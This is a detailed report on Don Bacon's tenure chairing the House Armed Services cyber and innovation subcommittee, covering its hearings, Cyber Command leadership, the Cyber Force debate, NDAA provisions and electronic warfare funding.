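# Don Bacon's chairmanship of the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation

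## The subcommittee and the change of chair in 2024

Don Bacon, a Republican US representative from Nebraska's 2nd Congressional District, has chaired the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (CITI) since spring 2024. The subcommittee oversees the US military's cyber operations, its information technology, most of its research and its use of artificial intelligence. Bacon took over mid-Congress from Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who resigned that April. He kept the post when a new Congress met in January 2025 and will leave both it and the House in January 2027.

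The House Armed Services Committee has seven subcommittees. Its chairman in this period is Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican. The committee's main product is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes military spending. Each NDAA is named for the fiscal year it covers, and fiscal year 2025 (FY25) began in October 2024. Most of the provisions a subcommittee chair gets into law are part of this bill.

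### What the subcommittee oversees

According to Defense One's *House Lawmakers Split Oversight of Cyber, Intel* (2021), the committee dissolved an older subcommittee on intelligence and emerging threats in February 2021 and divided its work between two new ones. One of them was the subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems (CITI). It was later renamed but kept the abbreviation, and the old name still appears, for example in Breaking Defense's profile of Bacon, *Who's Who in Defense* (2025).

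Members adopted the current division of responsibilities on January 15, 2025, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026). The subcommittee has full responsibility, meaning "policy and programs and accounts", for artificial intelligence, cyber security, cyber operations, cyber forces, information technology, and science and technology. Science and technology includes defense-wide research and testing, except for missile defense. The subcommittee is responsible only for policy on software purchasing, the electromagnetic spectrum and electromagnetic warfare.

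"Policy" covers statutes, regulations and directives, while "programs and accounts" covers buying and modernizing equipment and the funding lines behind it. A CITI chair can therefore write rules and demand plans for electronic warfare, such as jamming enemy radar or protecting friendly radios, but the Subcommittee on Tactical Air and Land Forces handles the money for electronic warfare aircraft. The full committee keeps some subjects to itself, including acquisition policy, the organization and reform of the Department of Defense, and ongoing military operations. So Rogers would be the first to take up a general rewrite of how the Pentagon buys things or the creation of a new military service.

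On an archived page from December 2022, the House Armed Services Committee already listed the electromagnetic spectrum and electromagnetic warfare in the subcommittee's remit, in the same words as today. Both subjects therefore date from the subcommittee's first Congress, before Gallagher or Bacon held the chair, so the committee did not add them to suit Bacon, a former electronic warfare officer. The only difference between the two texts is that the 2022 remit also included information operations. Policy on that subject now sits with the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Special Operations.

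### What a chair can do

A subcommittee chair's strongest power is control of the calendar. Under the committee's rules, legislation gets a hearing or a markup (a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it) only when the chair calls one or a majority of members insists. The chair sets the dates after consulting Rogers, the other subcommittee chairs and the subcommittee's ranking member (its senior minority-party member), Ro Khanna, a California Democrat. The chair must announce a hearing a week ahead unless there is good cause to hold it sooner. The chair also chooses the subject and the witnesses, and so decides which officials have to defend which programs in public. Witnesses must submit written testimony 48 hours before they appear.

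The subcommittee can issue a subpoena only if Rogers agrees, after consultation with the full committee's ranking member, and by a majority vote with a majority of members present. Rogers or a member the committee designates signs the subpoena, and only the full House can enforce it.

Chairs mostly write letters. In December 2024, Bacon wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to ask how the department was responding to Salt Typhoon, a China-linked hacking campaign, according to The Record's *Rep. Don Bacon on cyber deterrence*. He also asked about a plan to revamp Cyber Command, which conducts and defends against military operations in computer networks. Such letters have no legal force, but they tend to get an answer because the sender will help write the next defense bill.

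The chair has the most influence through the subcommittee print, or mark, which is the part of the House committee's draft NDAA that a subcommittee prepares. Staff draft most of it, and the chair decides what goes in. Like any other member, the chair can also offer amendments when the full committee marks up the bill and when it reaches the House floor. Rogers has more power than the subcommittee chair throughout the process. He decides which measures go to which subcommittee, and he can take a measure back with a majority vote of the committee.

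### From print to law

On June 13, 2023, while Gallagher was chair, the subcommittee passed its print for the FY24 NDAA. WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2023) reproduces a press release from his office that lists a provision to "codify the elevation" of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military use. Defense Secretary Austin had elevated the unit that April by having it report directly to him. A later secretary could have reversed that with a memo, but a statute would make it harder.

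The print then went to the full committee, which merged it with the other subcommittees' work, amended the result and approved it later in June. The House passed the bill in July 2023, and the Senate passed its own version, written by the Senate Armed Services Committee, the same month. Negotiators from the two chambers settled on a single text, which both chambers passed in December (Harris, 2023, *Congress passed the FY24 defense policy bill*). President Joe Biden signed it before the end of the month. The DIU provision remained in the final law as a section that made the unit permanent by statute.

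Few provisions come through this process untouched, and many disappear, which makes credit hard to assign. By the time a sentence becomes law, the subcommittee, the full committee, the House, the Senate and often the Pentagon's lawyers have had a chance to change it, and the Senate may have started with something similar. A match between a subcommittee print and the final act is evidence of influence, but weaker than the press releases tend to imply. Gallagher fairly candidly called the 2023 mark "the starting place".

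An NDAA authorizes spending, which means Congress approves a program up to some amount. The money comes from separate appropriations bills, which different committees write. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for FY27, with military construction and nuclear weapons funded in other bills. It also notes that in FY25, for the first time, the military spent an entire fiscal year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap that largely extends the previous year's funding. In the first NDAA of Bacon's chairmanship, Congress authorized new work for FY25, but it never passed a regular defense appropriations bill to pay for that work.

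### What Gallagher left behind

Gallagher had organized the subcommittee's work in 2023 and 2024 around three questions. The first was whether the Pentagon was prepared for an invasion of Taiwan that, in his view, had "already begun in cyberspace." The second was which technologies would matter most in a future war and what kept the Pentagon from adopting them quickly. The third was whether the military services were well organized to recruit, train and equip cyber personnel.

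The FY24 print followed from these. Besides the DIU provision, it would have reorganized the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, improved the department's view of activity on its own networks, and required the department to assess its suppliers' cyber defenses. It called for metrics on how often new technology enters regular use, and for a plan to set up a Defense Venture Advisory Board. Gallagher also wanted university research better protected from theft by the Chinese Communist Party.

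Gallagher was visibly impatient at the subcommittee's hearing on March 22, 2024, which the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025) records in full. He noted that the Armed Services Committee had already held nine hearings in that Congress on the adoption of new technology. He complained that every year the defense secretary promises to end the "valley of death", the gap in which a working prototype fails to become a funded military program, and that one could copy and paste the speech from one year to the next. He told the witnesses that the Defense Department seemed to have made little progress on its own directives about AI, software and "zero trust", a security approach in which a network keeps checking every user and device instead of trusting those already inside.

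John Sherman, the department's chief information officer, testified that it had placed more than 47 orders in a year under a new cloud computing contract, with over 50 more on the way. Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who ran the agency that operates much of the military's network, reported that a zero-trust system called Thunderdome had reached 15 sites in 2023 and would reach more than 60 in 2024. Craig Martell, head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), argued that a central office could not build all of the department's AI. He thought it should work on the data first, then the measurements, then the AI, while giving units in the field the tools to build their own. Martell was due to leave the post on April 15, in the same month that the subcommittee changed chairs.

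Khanna raised a useful question for the next chair when he asked whether Congress had already passed the laws it needed and now only had to see them carried out. If not, he wanted two or three concrete recommendations for new legislation.

Later that spring, the subcommittee considered Cyber Command's FY25 budget request in a hearing the House Armed Services Committee listed as "Cyber in an Era of Persistent Engagement". Persistent engagement is the command's doctrine of constantly contending with adversaries in networks instead of waiting for an attack. By the time Bacon became chair, the subcommittee had already held its hearings on two of the subjects he would care about most.

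### The handover

Gallagher's resignation took effect at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, April 24, 2024, according to his letter in the Congressional Record (2024). Inside Defense gave the date as April 19, but this report uses April 24 because the letter is the formal act. John Moolenaar of Michigan replaced Gallagher almost immediately as chair of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, while the CITI chair stayed empty a little longer.

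Rogers announced Bacon's appointment by May 6, within twelve days of the resignation. Bacon came from outside the subcommittee; he is not among the eight Republicans listed besides Gallagher on the roster printed with the March hearing. He had been leading the committee's Quality of Life Panel, which dealt with the living conditions of service members and their families. Rogers praised that work and called Bacon "a proven leader for national defense" who would bring expertise on staying ahead of adversaries in "the digital space". Bacon made broad promises to support better cybersecurity and to advance AI and other emerging technologies, and said that "we must make modernization and innovation a priority".

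Bacon had retired from the Air Force as a brigadier general after specializing in electronic warfare, intelligence and reconnaissance. As a colonel and then a brigadier general, he had served alongside Timothy Haugh, who by 2024 led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

Bacon probably shaped little of the FY25 print. The full committee approved its bill on May 22, 2024, between sixteen days and four weeks after he became chair. By the time he took over, the budget hearings had ended and staff must have drafted most of the text. The Record likewise describes a "late start", with Bacon getting the gavel just as lawmakers were preparing to take up the bill. He could still have added, cut or amended provisions in those weeks, but the print is not a good guide to his agenda. The first NDAA he could shape from the beginning was the one for FY26.

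### Bacon's priorities and a full term

Rogers reappointed Bacon on January 7, 2025, according to Bertuca (2025), in *House Armed Services Committee GOP roster announced*. That same month, in the interview with The Record, Bacon named three priorities for the subcommittee:

- restoring deterrence in cyberspace, above all against China
- rebuilding the military's capacity for electronic warfare
- buying commercial software much faster

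AI, which had been in the May 2024 statement, was not a separate item. Bacon left room for additions and said he wanted to include the Democrats.

*Bacon Welcomes Members to Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation*, from Rep. Don Bacon's office, lists ten Republicans and nine Democrats on the new subcommittee. Besides Bacon, the Republicans were Elise Stefanik, Pat Fallon, Brad Finstad, Morgan Luttrell, Jen Kiggans, Rich McCormick, Lance Gooden, John McGuire and Jeff Crank. Khanna stayed on as ranking member, and the other Democrats were Seth Moulton, Bill Keating, Chrissy Houlahan, Jason Crow, Mikie Sherrill, Pat Ryan, George Whitesides and Eugene Vindman. Only eight of the nineteen, four from each party, had been on Gallagher's subcommittee in March 2024.

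### Three defense bills

Three NDAAs fall within Bacon's tenure. Two are law, and the third was close to a final text in early December 2026.

| Bill | Committee vote | House vote | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY25 (H.R. 8070) | 57–1, May 2024 | 217–199, June 2024 | Law since December 2024 |
| FY26 (H.R. 3838) | 55–2, July 2025 | 231–196, September 2025 | Law since December 2025 |
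| FY27 (H.R. 8800) | 44–12, June 2026 | 216–212, July 2026 | Awaiting a final House–Senate text |

The FY25 and FY26 acts became law under other bill numbers, because Congress put the negotiated texts into different bills. H.R. 3838 contains the House's version of the FY26 act, which differs from the law.

The committee votes show support thinning, but they were on the whole bill, so they give little information about Bacon's part of it. The House and Senate committees had both approved their FY26 drafts by mid-July 2025, as Shane (2025) reported in *House panel advances DOD policy bill with sweeping acquisition reforms*. The FY27 markup was rougher. It took 14 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026), and the debates over the Iran war were politically charged, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027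 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026).

The floor vote on July 22 ran largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By then the bill also included the SAVE America Act, a voter eligibility measure unrelated to cyber policy (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*).

In mid-October the FY27 bill still existed in two versions, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two. On December 4, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that leaders might release the combined text within days.

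### The end of the tenure

The FY27 act will be Bacon's last as chair, since he did not run again in 2026. Denise Powell, a Democrat and political organizer, won his Nebraska seat in November against Brinker Harding, a Republican on the Omaha City Council (CBS News, *Democrats flip House seat held by Trump critic Don Bacon in Nebraska*, 2026). Democrats also won back the House (CBS News, *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*, 2026), so the chair would have passed to a Democrat even if Bacon had stayed.

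The next chair will therefore be a Democrat. Khanna holds the senior Democratic seat on the subcommittee, so he is an obvious candidate but is not guaranteed the post. Committees usually fill these posts when a new Congress organizes in January, as Rogers did in 2025. Adam Smith of Washington, the full committee's ranking member and a former chairman, is seeking to lead it again. Sampson (2026) reported in *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair* that Smith wants closer scrutiny of the Trump administration's military operations abroad.

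## Cyber Command, deterrence and who should lead

Deterrence in cyberspace was first among Bacon's priorities in January 2025. He argues that China attacks American networks every day and keeps doing so because it suffers no consequences. He told The Record that he wanted Cyber Command to be more aggressive, though he saw little point in boasting about the results as long as Beijing felt them. By May 2025 he was saying that the United States was already at war in cyberspace and should stop talking as if the conflict were still to come.

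### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The argument rests mainly on two hacking groups backed by the Chinese government. Volt Typhoon broke into infrastructure such as power, water and transport systems. Salt Typhoon broke into telephone networks, and Bacon thought in January 2025 that the hackers were probably still inside them.

Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, gave the subcommittee a fuller official account in *CYBERCOM Posture* (Sutton, 2026). She wrote that China had moved beyond traditional espionage and was placing in American infrastructure disruptive tools that it could use in a war to delay deployments and disrupt military logistics. The hackers exploited known flaws and "zero-days", which defenders do not yet know about. They persisted even after investigators found them, and they are hard to remove because their intrusions spread across public and private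 systems.

Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon pose different problems for deterrence, although Sutton and Bacon both treat them as parts of one problem. Volt Typhoon's intrusions look like preparation for sabotage, and the US can plausibly threaten to answer sabotage in kind. Salt Typhoon's were mostly espionage, which the National Security Agency (NSA) also conducts against foreign networks. It is much less clear what penalty would be proportionate for espionage, or what China would have to stop doing to avoid one.

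Austin left office on January 20, weeks after Bacon sent him questions about Salt Typhoon and Cyber Command, so it fell to a new administration to answer them. In May, Bacon asked the new administration's officials the question about Cyber Command.

### The hearing of May 16, 2025

Both witnesses were filling in. Laurie Buckhout was performing the duties of the assistant secretary for cyber policy until the Senate could confirm Sutton. Lieutenant General William Hartman was acting commander of Cyber Command because the administration had removed General Timothy Haugh on April 3.

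Bacon opened with Haugh's firing, according to Rev's transcript, *Cyber Defense and Warfare Hearing*. He called Haugh the most cyber-experienced officer ever to hold the job and said the firing had only helped Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. He did not ask the witnesses to defend it, but he said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have to answer for it before the committee. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, complained that Congress had received no explanation in six weeks. Another Democrat, Eugene Vindman, attributed the firing to Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist with access to President Trump.

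Bacon then turned to readiness. Hartman (2025) reported in *Posture Statement of Lieutenant General William J. Hartman* that all the services' cyber components had reached "foundational" readiness, the basic standard for staffing and training their teams. Bacon was glad but did not think a milestone that had taken more than a dozen years was worth celebrating. He also asked that the readiness figures sent to Congress be "meaningful, accurate, and honest", which suggests he did not entirely trust them.

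Bacon learned less from his other questions. When he asked whether the administration would loosen the rules of engagement, Buckhout declined to pre-empt Hegseth and Trump. Hartman acknowledged there was an "authorities and policy piece" to work on and offered to say more in closed session. Bacon also said his staff had reviewed the generals and admirals of every service and found only one who had extensive cyber experience before reaching that rank. Hartman thought the services had done a good job of educating senior officers about cyber, but he somewhat supported Bacon's point by adding that his own deputy was a surface warfare officer and his chief of staff an infantryman.

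Hartman's main evidence of progress was that Cyber Command had carried out more than 6,000 successful operations in 2024, about 25% more than in 2023, and was on pace to exceed that in 2025. It had also managed over $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2024 under budget powers Congress had given it. The operations figure shows a busier command, but Hartman did not say how many of the operations were offensive, how many concerned China, or what counted as success.

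Democrats asked about the administration's staff cuts. Hartman expected Cyber Command to lose between 5% and 8% of its workforce, though he said nobody had left against their will. He hoped the department would soon lift a hiring freeze. Bacon sided with the Democrats, saying he could accept reductions at Pentagon headquarters but not at a command in daily conflict with Russia and China.

He was also more forthcoming than the witnesses about a reported pause in offensive operations against Russia. In March, a Pentagon social media account had denied that Hegseth canceled or delayed any such operations. Buckhout could not confirm a pause. Bacon interrupted to say he had looked into it himself and there had been a one-day pause, which he called typical during negotiations.

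### One leader or two

One officer leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, an arrangement known as the dual-hat. The Record reported in early 2025 that people on Trump's transition team wanted to end it. Bacon objected that most Cyber Command operations start with the NSA, since nobody can attack a target without first knowing it, and that the NSA supplies most of the people on the teams. He wanted one four-star officer to set direction for two three-star deputies. He said that with two four-stars, cooperation would depend on their personalities.

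In January Bacon had described himself as one voice on the committee who might get "run over", but by May he was speaking for the leadership of both Armed Services committees when he told the department it had no allies there on this issue. Khanna backed him at the hearing. In his prepared remarks, published as House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Opening Statement (As Prepared)*, Khanna also credited the dual-hat with enabling the command's partnership with the intelligence agencies. Since 2016, the law has barred the department from ending the arrangement until the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs certify that doing so would not pose unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's effectiveness.

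There is a serious case for two leaders, because each organization is large enough to need someone full-time and their interests sometimes conflict. An intelligence agency that has secretly entered a foreign network usually wants to keep listening, while a military command may want to use that access for an attack, which tends to reveal it. Under the dual-hat, one officer settles that conflict, possibly without anyone else hearing the losing side. Other combatant commands rely on intelligence agencies they don't run, so Bacon's point about dependence doesn't by itself show that one person must hold both jobs.

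Bacon still has the better practical argument as long as the NSA supplies so much of Cyber Command's staff and targeting. But removing one general in 2025 left both organizations without a permanent head, a risk Bacon did not address.

### The vacancy and General Rudd

The gap lasted about eleven months. In late 2025, after the AI company Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its technology to automate break-ins, Bacon went on CBS to complain. The Daily Wire's *'We're Rudderless'* reports that he said Cyber Command had gone eight months without a commander, the top two NSA posts were also vacant, and American cyber capabilities were "going backward". He had been pressing the White House to act. "Rudderless" was an exaggeration, since Hartman was running both organizations in an acting capacity, but an acting commander is in a weak position to push through a reorganization.

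Bacon could do little more than complain, because the president nominates the commander and only the Senate votes. The Senate confirmed General Joshua Rudd in March 2026 by 71 to 29, according to the legislative news service Legis1. Rudd had long experience in the Indo-Pacific but had not held any of the cyber leadership posts usual for the job. The administration had replaced the officer Bacon considered the most cyber-experienced in the command's history with the kind of general he had complained about in May.

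Rudd took both posts, so the dual-hat arrangement remained. In his April 28 written testimony to the Senate committee, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), he credited the arrangement with letting him decide "at the speed of war".

He and Sutton had appeared before Bacon's subcommittee a week earlier, on April 21. Legis1 reports that Rudd counted more than 8,000 missions in 2025, over 25% more than in 2024. Taken with Hartman's figures, that implies growth of about two thirds in two years, from roughly 4,800 operations in 2023. Yet Sutton's testimony for the same hearing described China as undeterred. Bacon had asked for a more active command and by this measure there was one, but the Pentagon's own assessment gives no sign that the activity had changed China's behavior. (Some of it had nothing to do with China: the command also supported operations in Venezuela and Iran.)

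Sutton did agree with Bacon that a purely defensive posture was no longer enough. Rudd told the Senate that the White House's new *Cyber Strategy for America*, released in March 2026, gave the command more operational latitude. That at least partly answers Bacon's question about rules of engagement, though the answer came from the president rather than the subcommittee.

Democrats again pressed on workforce cuts, this time those driven by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. The worry extended to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's network. Internal Pentagon memos reported by The Intercept warned of an "extreme risk for loss of service" there. The witnesses denied that the force was weaker. Rudd said the aim was to deepen the skills of existing people instead of continuing to add more. In his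 Senate statement a week later, he described the force as ready but "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". Those positions are hard to reconcile unless the command intends to grow later.

The strain became more visible over the year. In September Sutton said that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what the force could supply (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Several Cyber Command and NSA personnel had died by suicide that summer, and congressional sources said they saw the deaths as a turning point (Matishak, 2026, *Congress eyes new support for Cyber Command after recent suicide deaths*). Members of the subcommittee then asked appropriators for $11 million for a training and psychological support program (Matishak, 2026, *$11 million plan for psychological support at Cyber Command gets fresh boost*). Sarah Elfreth, a Maryland Democrat who sat in on the May 2025 hearing,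 had raised the shortage of mental health care during it, and Hartman replied that the command had hired its first psychologist that year.

### Cyber Command 2.0

Cyber Command 2.0 is the Pentagon's plan to change how it recruits, trains and keeps cyber personnel. It began under Austin, and Bacon promised in January 2025 to read it in good faith. In a written statement for a hearing in May, Hartman said the department had recently approved several of the plan's concepts. Buckhout told Bacon at the hearing that the new administration had reexamined the plan and decided it needed more work.

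Hegseth approved the revised version in the fall of 2025. Sutton said it rested on mastery, specialization and agility. It's meant to give operators longer careers and more specialized training, and to let commanders assemble teams for a particular mission. Hartman had said in May that the services would provide people with basic training, and Cyber Command would use its own authorities to turn them into experts.

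This is close to what Bacon wanted, but the executive branch made the decision. He asked officials for updates and kept raising the subject with them. Neither his questions nor the witnesses' answers show that he changed the design.

### A separate Cyber Force

The larger question is whether a separate service should recruit and train cyber personnel instead of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. Bacon told The Record in January 2025 that he was "not sold" on a separate service and preferred the model of Special Operations Command. Under that model, the existing services recruit and promote their own people, while a joint command sets common standards and buys specialized equipment.

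Hartman testified in May that Cyber Command had compared three options at Congress's request: the status quo, a model like Special Operations Command, and a new service. It also preferred the Special Operations model. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican on the subcommittee, was unconvinced. He pointed out that Special Operations Command prepares its forces but regional commanders usually direct them in the field, whereas Cyber Command would do both. He added that Navy SEALs and Air Force controllers do different jobs, while Cyber Command wants its operators to be interchangeable regardless of service. Hartman replied that his command had components and subordinate commands much like those of Special Operations Command. That did not really answer the second objection, because there is less reason for several services to produce operators separately if the operators are interchangeable.

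Bacon repeated at that hearing that he thought the Special Operations model was best, but said the services had to commit fully by supplying enough trained people and promoting cyber leaders. He was not sure they were doing the latter.

Advocates of a Cyber Force start from the same weakness. In *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, Lonergan and Montgomery (2026) object to treating the proposal as a verdict on Cyber Command's performance. The services raise the force that the command uses, so even a well-run command can receive too few trained people. Rudd conceded much of this in April 2026, when he told the subcommittee that some of Cyber Command's problems came from how the services ranked cyber against their other needs. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a different House subcommittee that a new service would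 close the gap faster than almost anything else, according to MeriTalk.

The arguments against a separate service are its cost and the disruption it would cause. In *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion and a minimum*, Stassis (2026) reported on a plan from two think tanks, which estimated that creating the service would take at least a year. The plan called for about 33,000 personnel, 20,000 of them on active duty, and placed the new service under the Army. Sutton told senators in January 2026 that Cyber Command 2.0 and a new service were separate debates and that both needed to take place (Defense One, 2026).

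In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 13 to reject Kirsten Gillibrand's amendment to create a Cyber Force, according to The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*. Opponents mostly argued for waiting until the National Academies, which advise the government on science, finished a study that Congress had ordered. In the House, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, drafted an amendment to the FY27 bill for the same purpose.

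Bacon has given no public sign of changing his mind since January 2025. His FY27 print has no section on a new service, but that is weak evidence because the full committee handles such questions. By his own test, though, the case for the Special Operations model looks weaker than it did, because the commander who depends on the services' buy-in has said he is not fully getting it.

### The information technology hearing of March 2026

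On March 26, 2026, the subcommittee questioned Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, about its networks. A separate article by Legis1 describes sharp exchanges over TeleMessage, a hacked tool for archiving messages from the Signal app. According to the article, Khanna gave an opening statement and a second witness, "Ms. Harrington", helped Davies with an answer.

The committee's record contradicts this. House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Cyber, Innovation Technologies, and Information Systems Subcommittee Hearing* lists Davies as the only witness and notes that Chrissy Houlahan read Khanna's statement for him. The question-by-question summary in Nimitz Tech (2026) includes no discussion of a messaging app. The exchange matches a hearing on May 8, 2025, when Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, testified to the subcommittee.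 According to Nimitz Tech's account, Whitesides asked her about TeleMessage, and she replied that the department did not use it. Legis1 almost certainly mixed up the two hearings, and "Harrington" is probably Arrington. Legis1's report on the April 2026 hearing also wrongly treats the FY26 NDAA as unfinished four months after it became law, so the mission count and the confirmation vote above deserve some caution.

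The real March hearing was calmer. Bacon's theme was that "if the networks don't work, well, nothing else will." He asked about contractors' security, industrial control systems and preparing encryption for quantum computers. Davies said that many control systems were old and not designed to be connected. When Houlahan asked whether staff cuts would slow the move to zero trust, Davies answered that progress depended more on leadership and priorities than on workforce size. She also wrote in *Transforming the Department of War's Technology Ecosystem and Cybersecurity Program* (Davies, 2026) that her office was reviewing who was responsible for what in information technology and cybersecurity. The same question appeared in Bacon's print two months later.

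### From the hearings to the defense bills

The best-known cyber provision in the FY25 law is the study of alternative force models, including a Cyber Force. Gillibrand championed it in the Senate. The same law let Cyber Command sign research agreements with partners in US territories such as Guam. In this period Congress also ordered the department to raise the status of its network defense headquarters, now called the Cyber Defense Command. Bacon became chair too late for any of these to be good evidence of his influence.

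The FY26 law expanded a special hiring system for cyber personnel by up to 500 positions with more competitive pay, according to Davies. It also set up a demonstration of near-real-time monitoring on weapon systems. Both measures address concerns that members raised in the subcommittee, but neither is on Bacon's own list of achievements.

The list in *Bacon Lauds Progress on FY26 Defense Policy Bill* has two items on military cyber policy. One called for major security upgrades to the department's mobile communications, and the other would have required a plan to establish a Joint Task Force Cyber for the Indo-Pacific. The task force is the clearest case of Bacon carrying an idea from a hearing into a bill. He asked witnesses in May how Cyber Command could better support regional commanders, and the committee approved his provision in July. The Senate wanted only a study of such task forces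 across the combatant commands, according to SC Media's *Congress eyes overhaul of Pentagon cyber operations*. Bacon's list dates from the committee stage, five months before the final law, so it cannot show that either provision survived.

Bacon's personal list for FY27, in *Bacon Lauds Progress on FY27 Defense Policy Bill*, includes faster development of cryptography to protect defense networks. The more important cyber provision is Section 1502 of the subcommittee print, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would make the defense secretary review the overlapping organizations that defend military networks and name one official accountable for the networks' security. The review would cover the chief information officer, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, Cyber Command and the Cyber Defense Command, among others.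 The secretary would report to Congress within 90 days of the law's enactment and finish any reorganization within a year.

The section would not let the secretary change any role that the law expressly assigns. The Record traces much of the friction to a dispute between the chief information officer and the assistant secretary over what counts as a cyber operation, and both offices base their claims partly on statute. The review could therefore describe the dispute and recommend legislation, but could not fully settle it.

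The Senate committee's bill goes further and would create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would also serve as chief information officer and principal cyber adviser. The change would take effect after two years. Negotiators had yet to choose between the two approaches or combine them.

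## Electronic warfare and the buying of commercial technology

Bacon's second priority was to rebuild electronic warfare. He attributes its decline to American dominance. After the 1991 Gulf War, he told The Record, electronic warfare looked expendable because a country needs it only in a tough fight. The services let equipment and skills waste away through the 1990s and, by his account, the 2010s as well. He believes the United States again faces a tough fight.

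Bacon spent 29 years in the Air Force. He commanded the 55th Electronic Combat Group, which flies Compass Call, an aircraft that jams enemy communications, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Representative Don Bacon* (2025). As a one-star general in the Pentagon between 2012 and 2014, he argued for electronic warfare, but three-star officers told him it was not a priority, according to Armada International's *Congress’ EMSO Champion*. He recalled at a talk in June 2025 that the F-35 fighter, the KC-46 tanker and new nuclear missiles came first, according to DefenseScoop's *Top lawmaker wants more progress on EW capabilities across services*.

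This background makes Bacon an expert on the subject and probably somewhat partial, since he usually uses Compass Call as his main example. But the problem extends beyond that aircraft. The Army has spent a decade rebuilding its own jamming equipment and delivered the first jammer from a regular program only in 2024.

### The Compass Call fleet

In December 2025 Bacon gave a keynote to the Association of Old Crows, a professional association for electronic warfare. He said the Pentagon now had the right leaders, organizations, doctrine and strategy, but not the budget, according to JED's *Congressman Bacon Wants a ‘Healthier’ EW Budget* (2025). He had made the same point more sharply in June, saying that "paper doesn't jam and paper doesn't hit missiles."

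His evidence was the EA-37B, the new version of Compass Call. US Indo-Pacific Command says it needs 21 of them. The Air Force had originally asked for six, and Congress funded four more by FY25. In 2025 Congress provided $400 million for another two, but the defense secretary's office spent the money on other priorities, which left the fleet at ten. (In June Bacon had spoken of 12 planned aircraft and a need for 22, the second figure coming from Air Combat Command. The two planned totals differ by exactly the number of aircraft the $400 million was supposed to buy, which may explain the gap.)

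Bacon had tried to specify how the Air Force would use money from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025. That September, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, Bacon (2025) proposed ordering the Air Force to add at least two EA-37Bs to its fleet and to buy two unmodified aircraft by the end of 2026. Everstine, in *Debrief*, reported that momentum toward a larger fleet had slowed after the July law.

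The House committee's FY27 bill authorizes $660 million for three more EA-37B Compass Call aircraft. Bacon includes this among 33 items he wrote or backed, but there is little sign that he added it. The committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027* lists the aircraft under the Subcommittee on Tactical Air and Land Forces, which Bacon sits on but does not chair. According to Miller's (2026) *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, the bill's total for buying Compass Call, $1.162 billion across two accounts, matches the president's request.

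Years of pressure from Bacon and his allies may have helped persuade the Pentagon to make the request, and the larger budget probably helped too. In late 2024 Bacon told Armada International that the real obstacle was a defense budget of 3% of national output, much of it taken up by nuclear modernization. The FY27 bill raises the budget to 4.5%. Pentagon officials may have understood the case for jamming aircraft better than Bacon thought, but ranked it below other priorities.

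Three more aircraft would bring the fleet to 13, well short of 21. House appropriators also allotted $660 million, according to *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (Breaking Defense, 2026). In mid-November, the Senate's version of that bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft.

### Who is in charge of the spectrum

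Bacon has had more success with organization, though much of it came before he was chair. When he arrived in Congress in 2017, he asked each service who was in charge of electronic warfare, and each named its vice chief of staff, who has many other responsibilities. Bacon wanted a one- or two-star officer he could hold accountable. He and other members of a congressional working group on electronic warfare got requirements for a new strategy, new doctrine and cross-functional teams into law. US Strategic Command now has a joint center for spectrum operations, and each combatant command has a planning cell. As chair, Bacon arranged a classified briefing for subcommittee members on Strategic Command's assessment of these capabilities.

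The main FY27 measure on electronic warfare policy came from two other members of the working group, Mark Messmer, an Indiana Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat. It orders a review of who should govern spectrum operations, what legislation that would require, and how far the Pentagon has carried out its 2020 strategy. The measure doesn't need the Senate's agreement because it's an instruction in the committee's report and not part of the bill. The Association of Old Crows, where Miller is director of advocacy, hopes it will lead to a new agency for the spectrum. That hope somewhat conflicts with Bacon's view in December that the right organizations were already in place.

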